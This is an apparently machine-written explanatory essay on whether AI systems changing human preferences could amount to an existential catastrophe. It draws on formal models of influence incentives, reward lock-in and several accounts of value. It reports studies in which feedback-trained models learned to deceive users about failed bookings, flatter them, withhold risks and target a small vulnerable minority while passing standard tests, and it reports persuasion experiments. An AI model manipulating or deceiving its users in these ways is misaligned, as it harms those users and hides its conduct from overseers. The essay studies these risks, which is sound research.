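# Can AI-caused changes in human preferences amount to a catastrophe, and on which accounts of value?

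## The claim and the terms it needs

People's preferences change throughout their lives through upbringing, habit, ageing, argument and the people around them. AI systems are now one of these influences. An assistant that suggests what to watch, explains the news and drafts messages to friends partly shapes what its user will want a year later. Some writers on AI safety hold that if such influence spread across a whole population and was never corrected, humanity could lose most of what its future might have been worth, even if nobody died and everybody ended up content. Whether they are right depends partly on what AI systems do to people and partly on what makes a life or a future good, which moral philosophers have never agreed on.

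The computer engineer Wei Dai stated the claim clearly in 2018 when he asked how to keep even "aligned" AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values. An aligned assistant is an AI system that tries to do what its user wants, though it is disputed whether a system that corrupts its user's values counts as aligned. The worry therefore applies even to an AI that is helping its user, possibly very well. Dai argued by analogy with machine learning. A system trained to classify images does well on pictures like those it learned from, but it can fail badly on unfamiliar ones and on "adversarial examples", which are inputs chosen because they make it fail. Dai saw no reason to think human values are more robust. People formed them in a narrow range of situations, and outside that range the values may stop applying or give nearly random answers. Assistants could carry people out of that range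 simply by being useful. They might give people great power faster than moral development can keep up, or invent pleasures that some part of human motivation cannot resist. At the user's own request, they might produce a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai granted that new technology would do some of this without AI, but AI makes inventions arrive faster than people learn to handle them safely.

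Dai distinguished this unintentional problem from deliberate manipulation, in which hostile AIs, or people using AIs, try to change others' values for their own benefit. Attackers have an advantage there because they can easily check whether a target has adopted the intended values, while a defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a clear test for that.

Preference manipulation is changing someone's preferences by means that bypass or exploit their judgement. A system might do this even with no hostile purpose behind it. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call for a new field of "Preference Science" and distinguish outright manipulation from preference change in general and from permissible preference change.

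### What counts as a change of preference

A preference is a person's ranking of outcomes, or a desire for one of them. Behaviour is a poor guide to preferences. Suppose a woman used to spend her evenings with friends and now spends them watching series that her assistant generates for her. Her friends may have moved away, in which case her circumstances have changed, but she would still rank an evening with them as high as before. She may have come to think, rightly or wrongly, that they find her dull, in which case a belief has changed. Or they may watch with her over a video link, in which case she has found a new means to the same end. Her preference has changed, in the sense that matters for Dai's claim, only if she now ranks company itself lower, so that she would rather watch alone even if her friends lived next door and were glad to see her.

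Decision theory makes the line between belief and preference exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on preferences, sets out a model that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1977. Let u(w) be how much a person values a complete way the world might be, w, and let P be the probabilities she assigns. The desirability of some state of affairs X is then the average of u over the worlds in which X is true, weighted by how likely she thinks each of them is, given X:

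U(X) = Σ P(w | X) · u(w)

The entry's example is a person who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. To use invented numbers, say sound teeth are worth 10 to her and a cavity 0, and she thinks the chance of sound teeth is 90 per cent with fluoride and 60 per cent without. Fluoride toothpaste then scores 9 and the other kind 6. If she stops believing that fluoride does anything, both score 6 and her preference disappears. But she wants sound teeth as much as before, so u has not changed. Jeffrey's model holds u fixed, so it covers only preference changes that come from changes in belief, and not a corruption of values, which would be a change in u.

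A change in preference that begins with new information can be more than a change of belief. News of a death can end someone's taste for parties by changing the person, without giving any evidence that parties are worse than they seemed. This matters for AI assistants because they work mostly through words. An assistant can tell its user only truths and still change what the user fundamentally cares about.

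Some economists would deny that u changes at all. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable tastes, the same for everyone, could explain even addiction. In their model, the heroin user has a constant taste for euphoria, but each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce, so use rises while the taste stays the same. On that view, AI could change people's beliefs and circumstances but not their underlying tastes, and Dai's claim would need restating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the opposite view, noting that many successful explanations of behaviour rely on preference change, that appetites shift with hormones, blood sugar and age, and that the idea of self-restraint makes little sense unless a person's motives can change. This seems the better view, since a model with fixed tastes may fit people's behaviour without describing what happened in their minds.

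### Changes a person would have refused

Most changes of preference do no harm, and many are welcome. An unwanted preference change is one that the person would have rejected beforehand, whether or not they approve of it afterwards. This definition depends on what Franklin and colleagues call meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, including how they should change. A meta-preference can concern the process of change as well as the result. For example, someone might be willing to give up an ambition after a hard conversation but appalled at the thought of being lulled out of it, even though they lose the ambition either way.

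We ask the earlier self because the change may have altered the standards the later self uses to judge it. A person who cares about understanding the world would see it as a loss to stop caring. Once they have stopped, they no longer have the concern that would make them miss it, so their contentment is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

The later view can also be better informed. A man who dreads fatherhood and then delights in it knows something he could not have known before, and few people would say that fatherhood corrupted him. So an "unwanted" change is one that the earlier person would have objected to. The term leaves open whether the change is bad and how much the objection should count.

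Gradual change makes the definition harder to apply, because someone may accept each week's small shift and still reject the total change over ten years. The relevant view is the one the person held before the process began, since almost any change would pass if each shift were judged only by the previous week's view.

### What "catastrophe" means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his later and more familiar definition, which says that such a risk threatens Earth-originating intelligent life with premature extinction or with "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *The precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This potential consists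 of all the futures still open to humanity. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague. Most of the potential must be gone and very little remain, but an outcome can still be a catastrophe if there is a remote chance of recovery.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, offers something closer to a measurement. Take the expected value that would disappear if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. An event C is an existential catastrophe if it removes a large enough fraction, α, of that amount:

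E[V] − E[V, supposing C] > α · (E[V] − E[V, supposing extinction])

Greaves suggests setting α at 90 per cent, though 50 per cent would also be reasonable, in her view. If extinction would mean losing 100 units of value, then with α at 90 per cent, a change in what people want counts as a catastrophe if it means losing more than 90 units. This test assumes that early extinction would be enormously bad, which Greaves acknowledges some moral views deny.

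A catastrophe here is the loss, hard or impossible to reverse, of most of the value humanity's future could have had. It need not look like a disaster. Ord compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may lock in terrible long-term outcomes. Greaves describes a dictatorship that advanced AI has made permanent. Only the inner circle knows it is permanent, and everyone else still reasonably hopes to overthrow it. On Greaves's preferred reading, the catastrophe happens at the takeover and would have happened even if nobody ever found out.

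The form of catastrophe that bears on preference change is what Ord calls unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". Ord divides such worlds by how many of their inhabitants want them. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the arrangement. The reference entry *Dystopia* borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, a society in which everyone gives themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day because everyone else must unite to kill anyone who stops. They all hate the rule, but nobody can safely be the first to break it. In an enforced dystopia, some people want the arrangement and impose it on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

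In a desired dystopia, most people want the world they have. Ord's examples are worlds in which humanity never recognises some serious form of harm, locks in a single fundamentalist religion, or unknowingly replaces itself with something much less valuable, such as machines that cannot feel. Aird (2020), in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, observes that perhaps nobody living in such a world would recognise it as a catastrophe. Such a world need not involve any jump in deaths or economic damage, the usual signs of a global disaster.

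Which worlds belong on the list depends on one's moral theory. *Dystopia* describes a future in which everyone permanently lives like the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries. Most people would call that a triumph, but a classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible total of good experience, might call it a dystopia because it falls so far short of what humanity could have achieved.

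### Four accounts of value

On the preference-satisfaction account, a life or an outcome is good to the extent that people get what they actually prefer. Its adherents disagree about whether a person benefits from gaining a new desire and having it met. On the proactive view she does, while on the reactive view she benefits only when desires she already has are met.

The idealised-preference account instead bases value on what people would want if they were informed and reflecting well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a version by Richard Arneson, based on the preferences a person would have after thorough deliberation "with full pertinent information, in a calm mood, while thinking clearly".

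On an objective account, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Friendship and knowledge are common candidates for such goods. The view that only pleasant experience matters is also an objective account in this sense, because it does not make value depend on what anyone prefers.

On another family of views, it matters how people came by their preferences. Two people may have the same desires, satisfied to the same degree, and still differ in how well things have gone for them, or in whether someone has wronged them, because only one of them arrived at those desires by her own judgement.

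### The contented population case

One imagined case makes it easier to compare these accounts. It is an illustration and not a forecast.

In a hypothetical world, people value friendship, inquiry and self-government. They quarrel with friends and make up, run for local office, and stay up late working on problems nobody pays them to solve. They all have aligned AI assistants, which save them trouble and learn what pleases them, and they rely on these assistants a little more each year. Nobody plans the result. After thirty years, the same people want only easy entertainment, such as stories, games and music that suit their mood, and they get as much of it as they like. They rarely see their old friends and don't mind. Elections have stopped because there are no candidates, and the assistants keep the water and power on.

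The assistants deceive nobody about any fact. Anyone who asks how people used to live, and how the change came about, gets a true and complete answer. Those who ask feel about their former concerns roughly as adults feel about the games they gave up at twelve. They would have refused all this if they had foreseen it at the start. They do not want to go back now, even though they are offered the old life again and help in recovering a taste for it.

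Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* is the obvious literary comparison. The New Atlantis' *Do We Want Dystopia?* (2020) remarks that the novel now reads less like a warning than like a list of aspirations, with boredom and sorrow abolished and entertainment always available. Unlike Huxley's citizens, the contented population does not owe its tastes to a state that breeds, conditions and drugs people. Nor is it ignorant in the way people are in several of Ord's examples, where they overlook a harm or do not realise what they are giving up. If the contented population is making a mistake, it is about what is worth wanting, and the accounts of value differ on whether such a mistake is possible.

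## How an assistant that serves its user can change what the user wants

Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse if she later asks it for fast food. But its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. So it soothes her. Alice goes back to eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, although the Alice who made the request would have been horrified.

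In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this story to show what can go wrong when developers treat a user's preferences as fixed. They use a formal model to explain how an assistant can score well with its user by changing what the user wants.

### A model in which the user can change

Engineers usually describe a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions the system can take, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores every step. The system is trained to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps. The reward function represents what the user wants, and it stays the same throughout.

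Carroll and colleagues model a user whose preferences can change. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, Rθ⟩. S is the set of states of the outside world, A is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of cognitive states the user could be in. A cognitive state, θ, covers everything in the user that affects how they judge the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function T gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the next θ, so an action can change the user as well as their surroundings. Each θ has its own reward function, Rθ, so the same action in the same circumstances can have a low score for the user's current cognitive state and a high score for a later one.

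θ is broader than a preference. Someone who merely learns a new fact may move to a new θ while wanting the same things as before. Carroll and colleagues accept this because current methods for learning what people want cannot cleanly separate a preference from a mood, a bias or a false belief. But it means that a result about θ is not automatically a result about what people fundamentally care about.

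In the paper's main example, a system decides at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. In his natural state, Bob scores seeing them at −100 and being left alone at +10. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores seeing them at +100 and being left alone at −100. If the system then leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state.

Suppose the system adds up the scores that Bob gives at each step, as the person he is at that step. If it shows him conspiracy theories every time, it loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each of the remaining H − 1:

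−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

If the system always leaves Bob alone, it earns 10H over H steps. Influencing him earns −100 over one step, compared with 10 for leaving him alone. Over two steps it earns 0 compared with 20, and over three steps 100 compared with 30. For three or more steps, the best policy is to make Bob a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. Nobody told the system to change Bob, but changing him maximizes the sum of his own ratings.

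Whether the system influenced Bob depends on what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes how their cognitive state is likely to develop, compared with inaction. There is an influence incentive if every policy that is best by the system's objective influences the person. The comparison is harder in practice. A news feed, for example, has to show something, and it is not obvious which selection would count as doing nothing.

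Theorem 1 of the paper generalises Bob's sums to a simple class of cases. The person has two possible cognitive states, nothing happens by chance, and the move from the first state to the second is irreversible. If the changed person's long-run average score per step under some policy is higher than the best long-run average the unchanged person could ever give, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises the running total will change the person. The loss from the change occurs once, but the gain recurs at every later step and eventually exceeds it. This holds however much the unchanged person dreads the change, as long as the dread has a finite score. Bob's case falls just outside the theorem, because he recovers when left alone, but the same arithmetic applies.

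Both the sums and the theorem put the scores of different selves on one scale, which greatly affects the result in another of the paper's examples. A person initially scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but once influenced scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both selves prefer inaction, yet over two or more steps the system gets the highest total by influencing the person at every step except the last, because the influenced self scores everything higher. A system that maximizes this total gains by making its user easier to please. The contented population could come about this way, with users rating their assistants more highly every year.

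### Whose judgement counts

The running total in Bob's case is what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward:

Σ Rθₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here, each moment is scored according to the person's cognitive state at that moment. This resembles the objective of recommender systems that use reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a higher score) to maximise clicks or viewing time over a long period. Scoring this way has some appeal because each moment is judged by the person living through it.

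Final reward uses the person's preferences at the end to judge everything that came before. People often understand their lives better in retrospect, but this objective gives the system even more freedom to change people. Even over a single step, the system scores higher by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because the Bob who looks back approves. Carroll and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method in which people compare a language model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. People rate an answer after it has already affected their frame of mind, so flattery, an air of authority and the omission of awkward facts can all raise the rating.

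The initial reward objective scores an assistant only by the preferences the person had at the start. For example, a developer might learn what a user wants, fix it in a reward model, and then train an assistant to satisfy it over long simulated conversations. This objective can still reward changing the user's preferences, even though it ignores the new ones. If Bob starts in his natural state, the system leaves him alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learned his preferences, the best policy keeps him one, and pulls him back if he somehow recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining on newer preferences may not help, because Bob will say he wants to stay as he is.

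An assistant that maximizes initial reward can also change the preferences it serves. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing poetry, but his assistant could motivate him to. Living as a poet would make him dislike that life. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will still push him into poetry and keep him there, because he would originally have rated that life highly. Once he is living it, he rates it at −10 at every step.

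Myopic reward counts only the next step, as judged by the person at that moment. Most recommender systems in use work roughly like this, and so does RLHF if one treats each whole reply as a single step. (The likeness to final reward comes from treating each word or part of a word as a step. These comparisons are loose, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge.)

The table gives the best policy under each objective.

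| Objective | Who scores each step | Bob, starting in his natural state | Derek, who wants to be a poet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Turn him into a conspiracy theorist, if there are three steps or more | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Turn him into a conspiracy theorist | Push him into poetry, then stop at the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry and keep him there |
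| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |

Final reward produces an odd policy for Derek because stopping lets him recover his ambition, so he approves of the poetry when he looks back. No row of the table gets both cases right. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all, including some that restrict influence and one that treats a single point of view as correct. They find that each objective either permits objectionable influence or often recommends doing nothing.

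Their example of a woman called Diana suggests that no formula would be enough. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has energy, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's scores are the same. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, but a rule based only on the scores has to treat the two alike. The model can therefore show that a system has an incentive to change someone, but deciding whether the change is a corruption requires a separate moral judgement.

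### Why a different horizon does not solve the problem

Influencing Bob yields a net gain only from the third step, so developers might try training systems that look one or two steps ahead. This would remove some kinds of influence. If a system plans only five steps ahead, it cannot discover a ten-step form of manipulation during training, and over a short period the later gains may not make up for the initial loss.

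Other kinds of influence bring an immediate reward. Clickbait gets a click now but leaves the reader disillusioned with the site later. A recommender that optimizes only for the next step will choose it, while a longer horizon makes the damage detectable. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon may also introduce other kinds of influence, such as building an addiction over many steps.

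As the horizon gets longer, the same kind of influence can become the better policy and then stop being so. In an example from the paper's appendix, inaction gets a reward of 1 at every step. Influence gets −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time. Over five steps, influence totals 4 and inaction 5, so inaction is better. Over six, influence leads by 10 to 6, and it remains better up to fifteen steps. At sixteen, inaction is better again, by 16 to 15. A developer who chose a horizon of three or twenty steps would therefore avoid this influence, while one who chose ten would produce it.

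It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A video recommender may choose one video at a time but score each by the predicted length of the viewer's whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if the company keeps retraining the recommender on the results, and its predictions are accurate enough, its choices approach those of a system that plans the entire session.

### Influence without an incentive

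AI systems may also change what people want when their objectives don't call for it. In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, the researcher Nora Ammann starts from performative prediction, in which a prediction affects the thing it predicts. For example, a platform whose recommendations shape what people watch can improve its forecasts by steering its viewers. Ammann expects AI assistants to do something similar. An assistant has to guess what its user wants, and it will guess better if the user's wants become simpler. It might narrow someone's tastes in food until they always ask for a burger and fries. The user's values can become poorer and more uniform in this way without any malice on the assistant's part.

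Micah Carroll replied that a system does not necessarily gain by making people predictable. It might do better by making their values change constantly, as long as those values stayed within a range where almost anything the system did would score well. Most recommenders look for the item a person is most likely to engage with now, and clickbait may make that person less predictable later. Carroll therefore distinguished accidental side effects from incentivised influence. When recommendations make everyone's viewing more alike, this is usually a side effect, like the changes in habits that followed the arrival of television. Influence is incentivised when a system trained over many steps learns to change the user because this raises its score, as in Bob's case. Carroll also thought that focusing on performative prediction put too much weight on profit-seeking firms. A wholly benevolent developer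 would still have to specify which changes in a user's values are legitimate, and nobody knows how to do that.

Ammann largely agreed, but answered that the distinction depends on how much of the system one counts as the optimiser. A single recommender may have no incentive to narrow anyone's tastes, but a highly automated economy as a whole may push in that direction as if it had such an incentive.

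Incentivised influence should become more effective as systems become more capable, and removing it lowers the system's reward, so further training may bring it back. Reward does not sustain influence that is only a side effect, but such influence may go unnoticed for longer because nobody was looking for it. The formal definition of an influence incentive does not separate the two, because it depends only on whether the best policies change the person. For example, if an objective rewarded a system purely for behaving at random, and random behaviour happened to change people, that would count as an influence incentive.

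Wei Dai's worry about unintentional corruption is mostly about side effects. An assistant trying to find what its user would like most has to search many possibilities, and it may find the human counterpart of an adversarial example, an option that appeals to the user only because of a flaw in the user's values. This could happen even if the assistant is really trying to find what is best.

Dai saw a dilemma in the obvious precaution of asking the user. An AI may face choices that it cannot settle by itself, and it may not know how to ask for help without risking corrupting the user. Suppose the user must decide whether to give up part of ordinary life for a new and intense pleasure. They cannot judge the pleasure without some idea of what it is like, but even a brief experience of it may settle their choice. A very cautious AI would do nothing, or keep choosing options that seemed safe but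 were not very good. A less cautious one might corrupt its user despite trying hard not to.

One researcher who discussed the problem with Dai thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly as well as react. Snap judgements may fail in strange situations, but explicit reasoning has worked well far outside the conditions humans evolved in. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but both can err in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, and a person can be confident enough in either to override the other. Dai pointed to cults and conspiracy theories as cases where people have already overcome this defence in others, and doubted that it would hold against stronger optimisation. Both positions rest on analogy, and explicit reasoning has never been tested against a persuader much more capable than a human.

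### Would such an AI be aligned?

One of Dai's readers objected that an assistant that corrupts its user may not be aligned at all, in which case the problem is the familiar one of building AI that does what people want. An AI aligned with Dai, the reader argued, would agree with Dai that corrupting people is wrong, so it would not do it on purpose. If it were much more intelligent than Dai, it would also foresee the accidental cases that Dai foresaw.

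Dai gave two replies. First, other people may not have thought about value corruption, or may not mind it much, and under some approaches to alignment their AIs would share this lack of concern and do little to prevent it. Dai thought this indifference was probably a mistake, which an AI ought to help its user correct. Second, even a user who cares a great deal may not be safe, because a more intelligent AI still faces the dilemma about asking. If technology advances faster than people's moral understanding, users will face many choices on which they have no settled view for the AI to follow.

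*The self-unalignment problem*, an essay on conflicts within one person's motives, describes two ways an assistant can go wrong when its user has such conflicts. In the first, someone asks an assistant to help them be more productive at work. Friends, family, sport and art compete with work for their attention, so one effective method is to make them stop caring about these things. The assistant may understand that the user does not "really" want this and still do it, because it is aligned with the request. An assistant can also go wrong by looking past the request. Asked for a nice holiday for a couple, it concludes that its user would leave their partner after enough reflection, and books somewhere horrible to bring on the break-up.

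The objection is right about some of these cases. A system that flatters people for good ratings is not trying to do what they want, and on most readings a system that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist isn't either. But the objection fails in Dai's cases, because an AI can try to do what its user wants and still change the user by accident. One could define "aligned" more strictly, so that no aligned AI changes its user in a way the user would have rejected. The objection would then be true by definition, but it would not help developers, who have no objective that reliably produces such an AI.

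### What models learn from user feedback

Companies have a commercial interest in training language models on their users' reactions, which cost nothing to collect and reflect what customers like. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and found that users gave favourable ratings, at least in the short term, to conversations with the potential to disempower them. Training on such ratings could therefore encourage more of these conversations, though the study did not test what a model would learn from the ratings.

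*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a version of this problem in a chatbot already in public use. The chatbot's developers built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. The predictions at first agreed well with other measures of quality, but they were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common, so the signal rewarded flattery. Users also tended to rate the final answer but not the clarifying question that led to it, so the signal favoured long answers over questions. After an experiment failed, the developers decided against training on the predictions directly. They still use them to help rank candidate replies, so some pressure towards flattery and long answers probably remains.

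Such pressure could build up over repeated rounds of training. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) describes one mechanism, which it calls plausible. Users may favour traits such as sycophancy, optimism or warmth, and their preferences may drift towards the habits of the models they talk to. If a company then retrains its model on fresh feedback, each round could strengthen those traits a little more. In a different kind of repeated training, which used synthetic documents, the paper found that traits rarely grew stronger, so one cannot assume that every such loop amplifies them.

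Direct tests of training for approval have mostly used simulated people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5 per cent more engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. This happened even when the researchers explicitly told the models to stay truthful. The study measured what the models said, not what their audiences wanted, and a voter can believe a false claim without changing what they fundamentally want from a government.

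An earlier experiment examined individual users more closely. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. It talked to simulated users, played by other language models, which rated its replies. The researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process. Within a few rounds, it learned harmful ways to get good ratings. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, agreed with extreme political opinions, and told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

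In these three settings, the model mostly indulged desires and opinions that users already had, or deceived them about facts. A fourth setting was closer to Bob's case, because the model influenced the user at one step and was rewarded at the next. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. The researchers acknowledge that this setting was unrealistic, because they had arranged for the harmful choice to turn out pleasantly.

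They also simulated therapy conversations in which only 2 per cent of users were open to such tactics and rewarded harmful validation. The model learned to recognise these users from clues about their character and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving the other 98 per cent appropriate advice. This makes the result harder to dismiss as a product of unrealistic simulated users, since only a small minority of real people would need to behave like the susceptible ones. Targeting so few users also makes the behaviour hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often found nothing wrong with the trained models, and in the 2 per cent case their scores were no different from the original model's.

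Countermeasures helped only in part. Mixing in safety training data improved scores on the standard tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but in the booking setting the model then learned a subtler behaviour, trying to talk the user out of the trip instead of lying about a failed booking. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. All of these models are small by 2026 standards.

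The theory predicts that some kinds of influence, including Bob's, increase reward only over longer horizons. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps and did not find significantly more harm than with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long horizons improve.

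## What experiments and usage data show about AI changing people's values

In about five minutes, a chatbot can change how wrong people think an act is, at least when its designers have told it to try. It is much less clear whether everyday use of an assistant gradually changes what people care about. Researchers have measured beliefs, attitudes (such as whether someone favours a policy or a candidate), choices, and values (the broad priorities that guide a person from one situation to another). Wei Dai's worry is about values. A shift in the other three may be a sign that someone's values have changed, or it may come entirely from new information.

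### Moral judgements after a five-minute conversation

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to change people's moral judgements. They showed 53 young adults in Hong Kong eight scenes of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler. In each round, participants rated one act from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral) and rated how much punishment it deserved. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to move the rating. In the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

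The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for a randomly chosen side if it was exactly 5. It was instructed not to reveal what it was doing.

| Mean immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot discussed something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

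These averages come from the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed in both directions. Among all 47, the push towards leniency moved the average from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81.

Because the first rating determined which way the chatbot pushed, regression to the mean could be mistaken for persuasion. Suppose a man's settled view of the teacher is 6, but he may say 5, 6 or 7 on a given day. If he first says 7, his next answer will probably be lower, even if nobody tries to persuade him. Likewise, someone whose settled view is 4 but who first says 3 will probably give a higher rating next time. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, so chance alone would tend to move them in the direction it pushed.

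The flat average in the table's last row does not rule out chance drift, because it combines scenes that started with high ratings and scenes that started with low ones, and their drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues therefore split the control scenes into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Over the five minutes of conversation, neither group's ratings changed significantly, but ratings of the discussed scenes did. This makes chance drift a poor explanation of the immediate effect, although the difference from the controls was only just significant in the lenient direction (p = 0.045).

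The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Between the second rating and the follow-up, control scenes that had started above 5 fell significantly, even though nobody had argued about them. Ratings of the scenes that the chatbot had argued about held steady. The paper presents this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two groups was shrinking. A better test, which the paper does not report, would compare the whole fall from first rating to follow-up with the fall in control scenes that started equally high. The paper also claims that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but regression to the mean could produce the same pattern.

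People in the control group chatted about cats, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of reflection. Five minutes of thinking about any scene might soften an extreme first reaction. A control chatbot that discussed the same scenes without taking sides would have separated the two effects.

Even the immediate shift may not be a change of values. When arguing for leniency, the chatbot had instructions to raise points such as the pressure the person was under, what they did not know, and whether the harm could be undone. A participant who decides that the manager was probably under pressure has changed a belief about the manager and may care about fairness as much as before. Punishment ratings also moved less. Overall, they shifted slightly in the chatbot's direction straight after the conversation, but this effect was gone two weeks later. Arguments for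 leniency did not significantly reduce the punishment people wanted, and arguments for strictness increased it only at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues reply that they had told the chatbot to target immorality, and that punishment is a separate kind of judgement. That may be right, but someone who had stopped minding an offence would probably also want a lighter penalty for it.

### Political persuasion

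Experiments on political persuasion are much larger, and they measure attitudes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved agreement by 8.3 points on average, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. When the researchers resurveyed participants from the first experiment a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

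Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran similar trials during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The AI argued for one of the two leading candidates, and the trials measured which candidate people preferred. The conversations changed this preference more than traditional video adverts usually do, and roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. But the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, so the effect in a real campaign could be different.

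AI is more persuasive than skilled humans in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions, across 18,978 conversations. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and could win cash prizes. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The AI lost its advantage over them only when the researchers restricted it to human message length and writing speed.

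Some trials also measured behaviour. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI raised more than three times as much in real donations to Save the Children as professional canvassers did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions. Research in other fields shows that a treatment can change people's attitudes without a matching change in behaviour, so behaviour is worth measuring separately. But a donation is not direct evidence of a new value, because a person who already cares about children may give after the AI convinces them that the charity works.

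The way models persuade suggests that much of the shift in people's attitudes comes from changed beliefs. In the 2025 experiments, models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points. Telling models to use moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's moral values, worked worse than just telling them to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

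### Influence that people did not ask for

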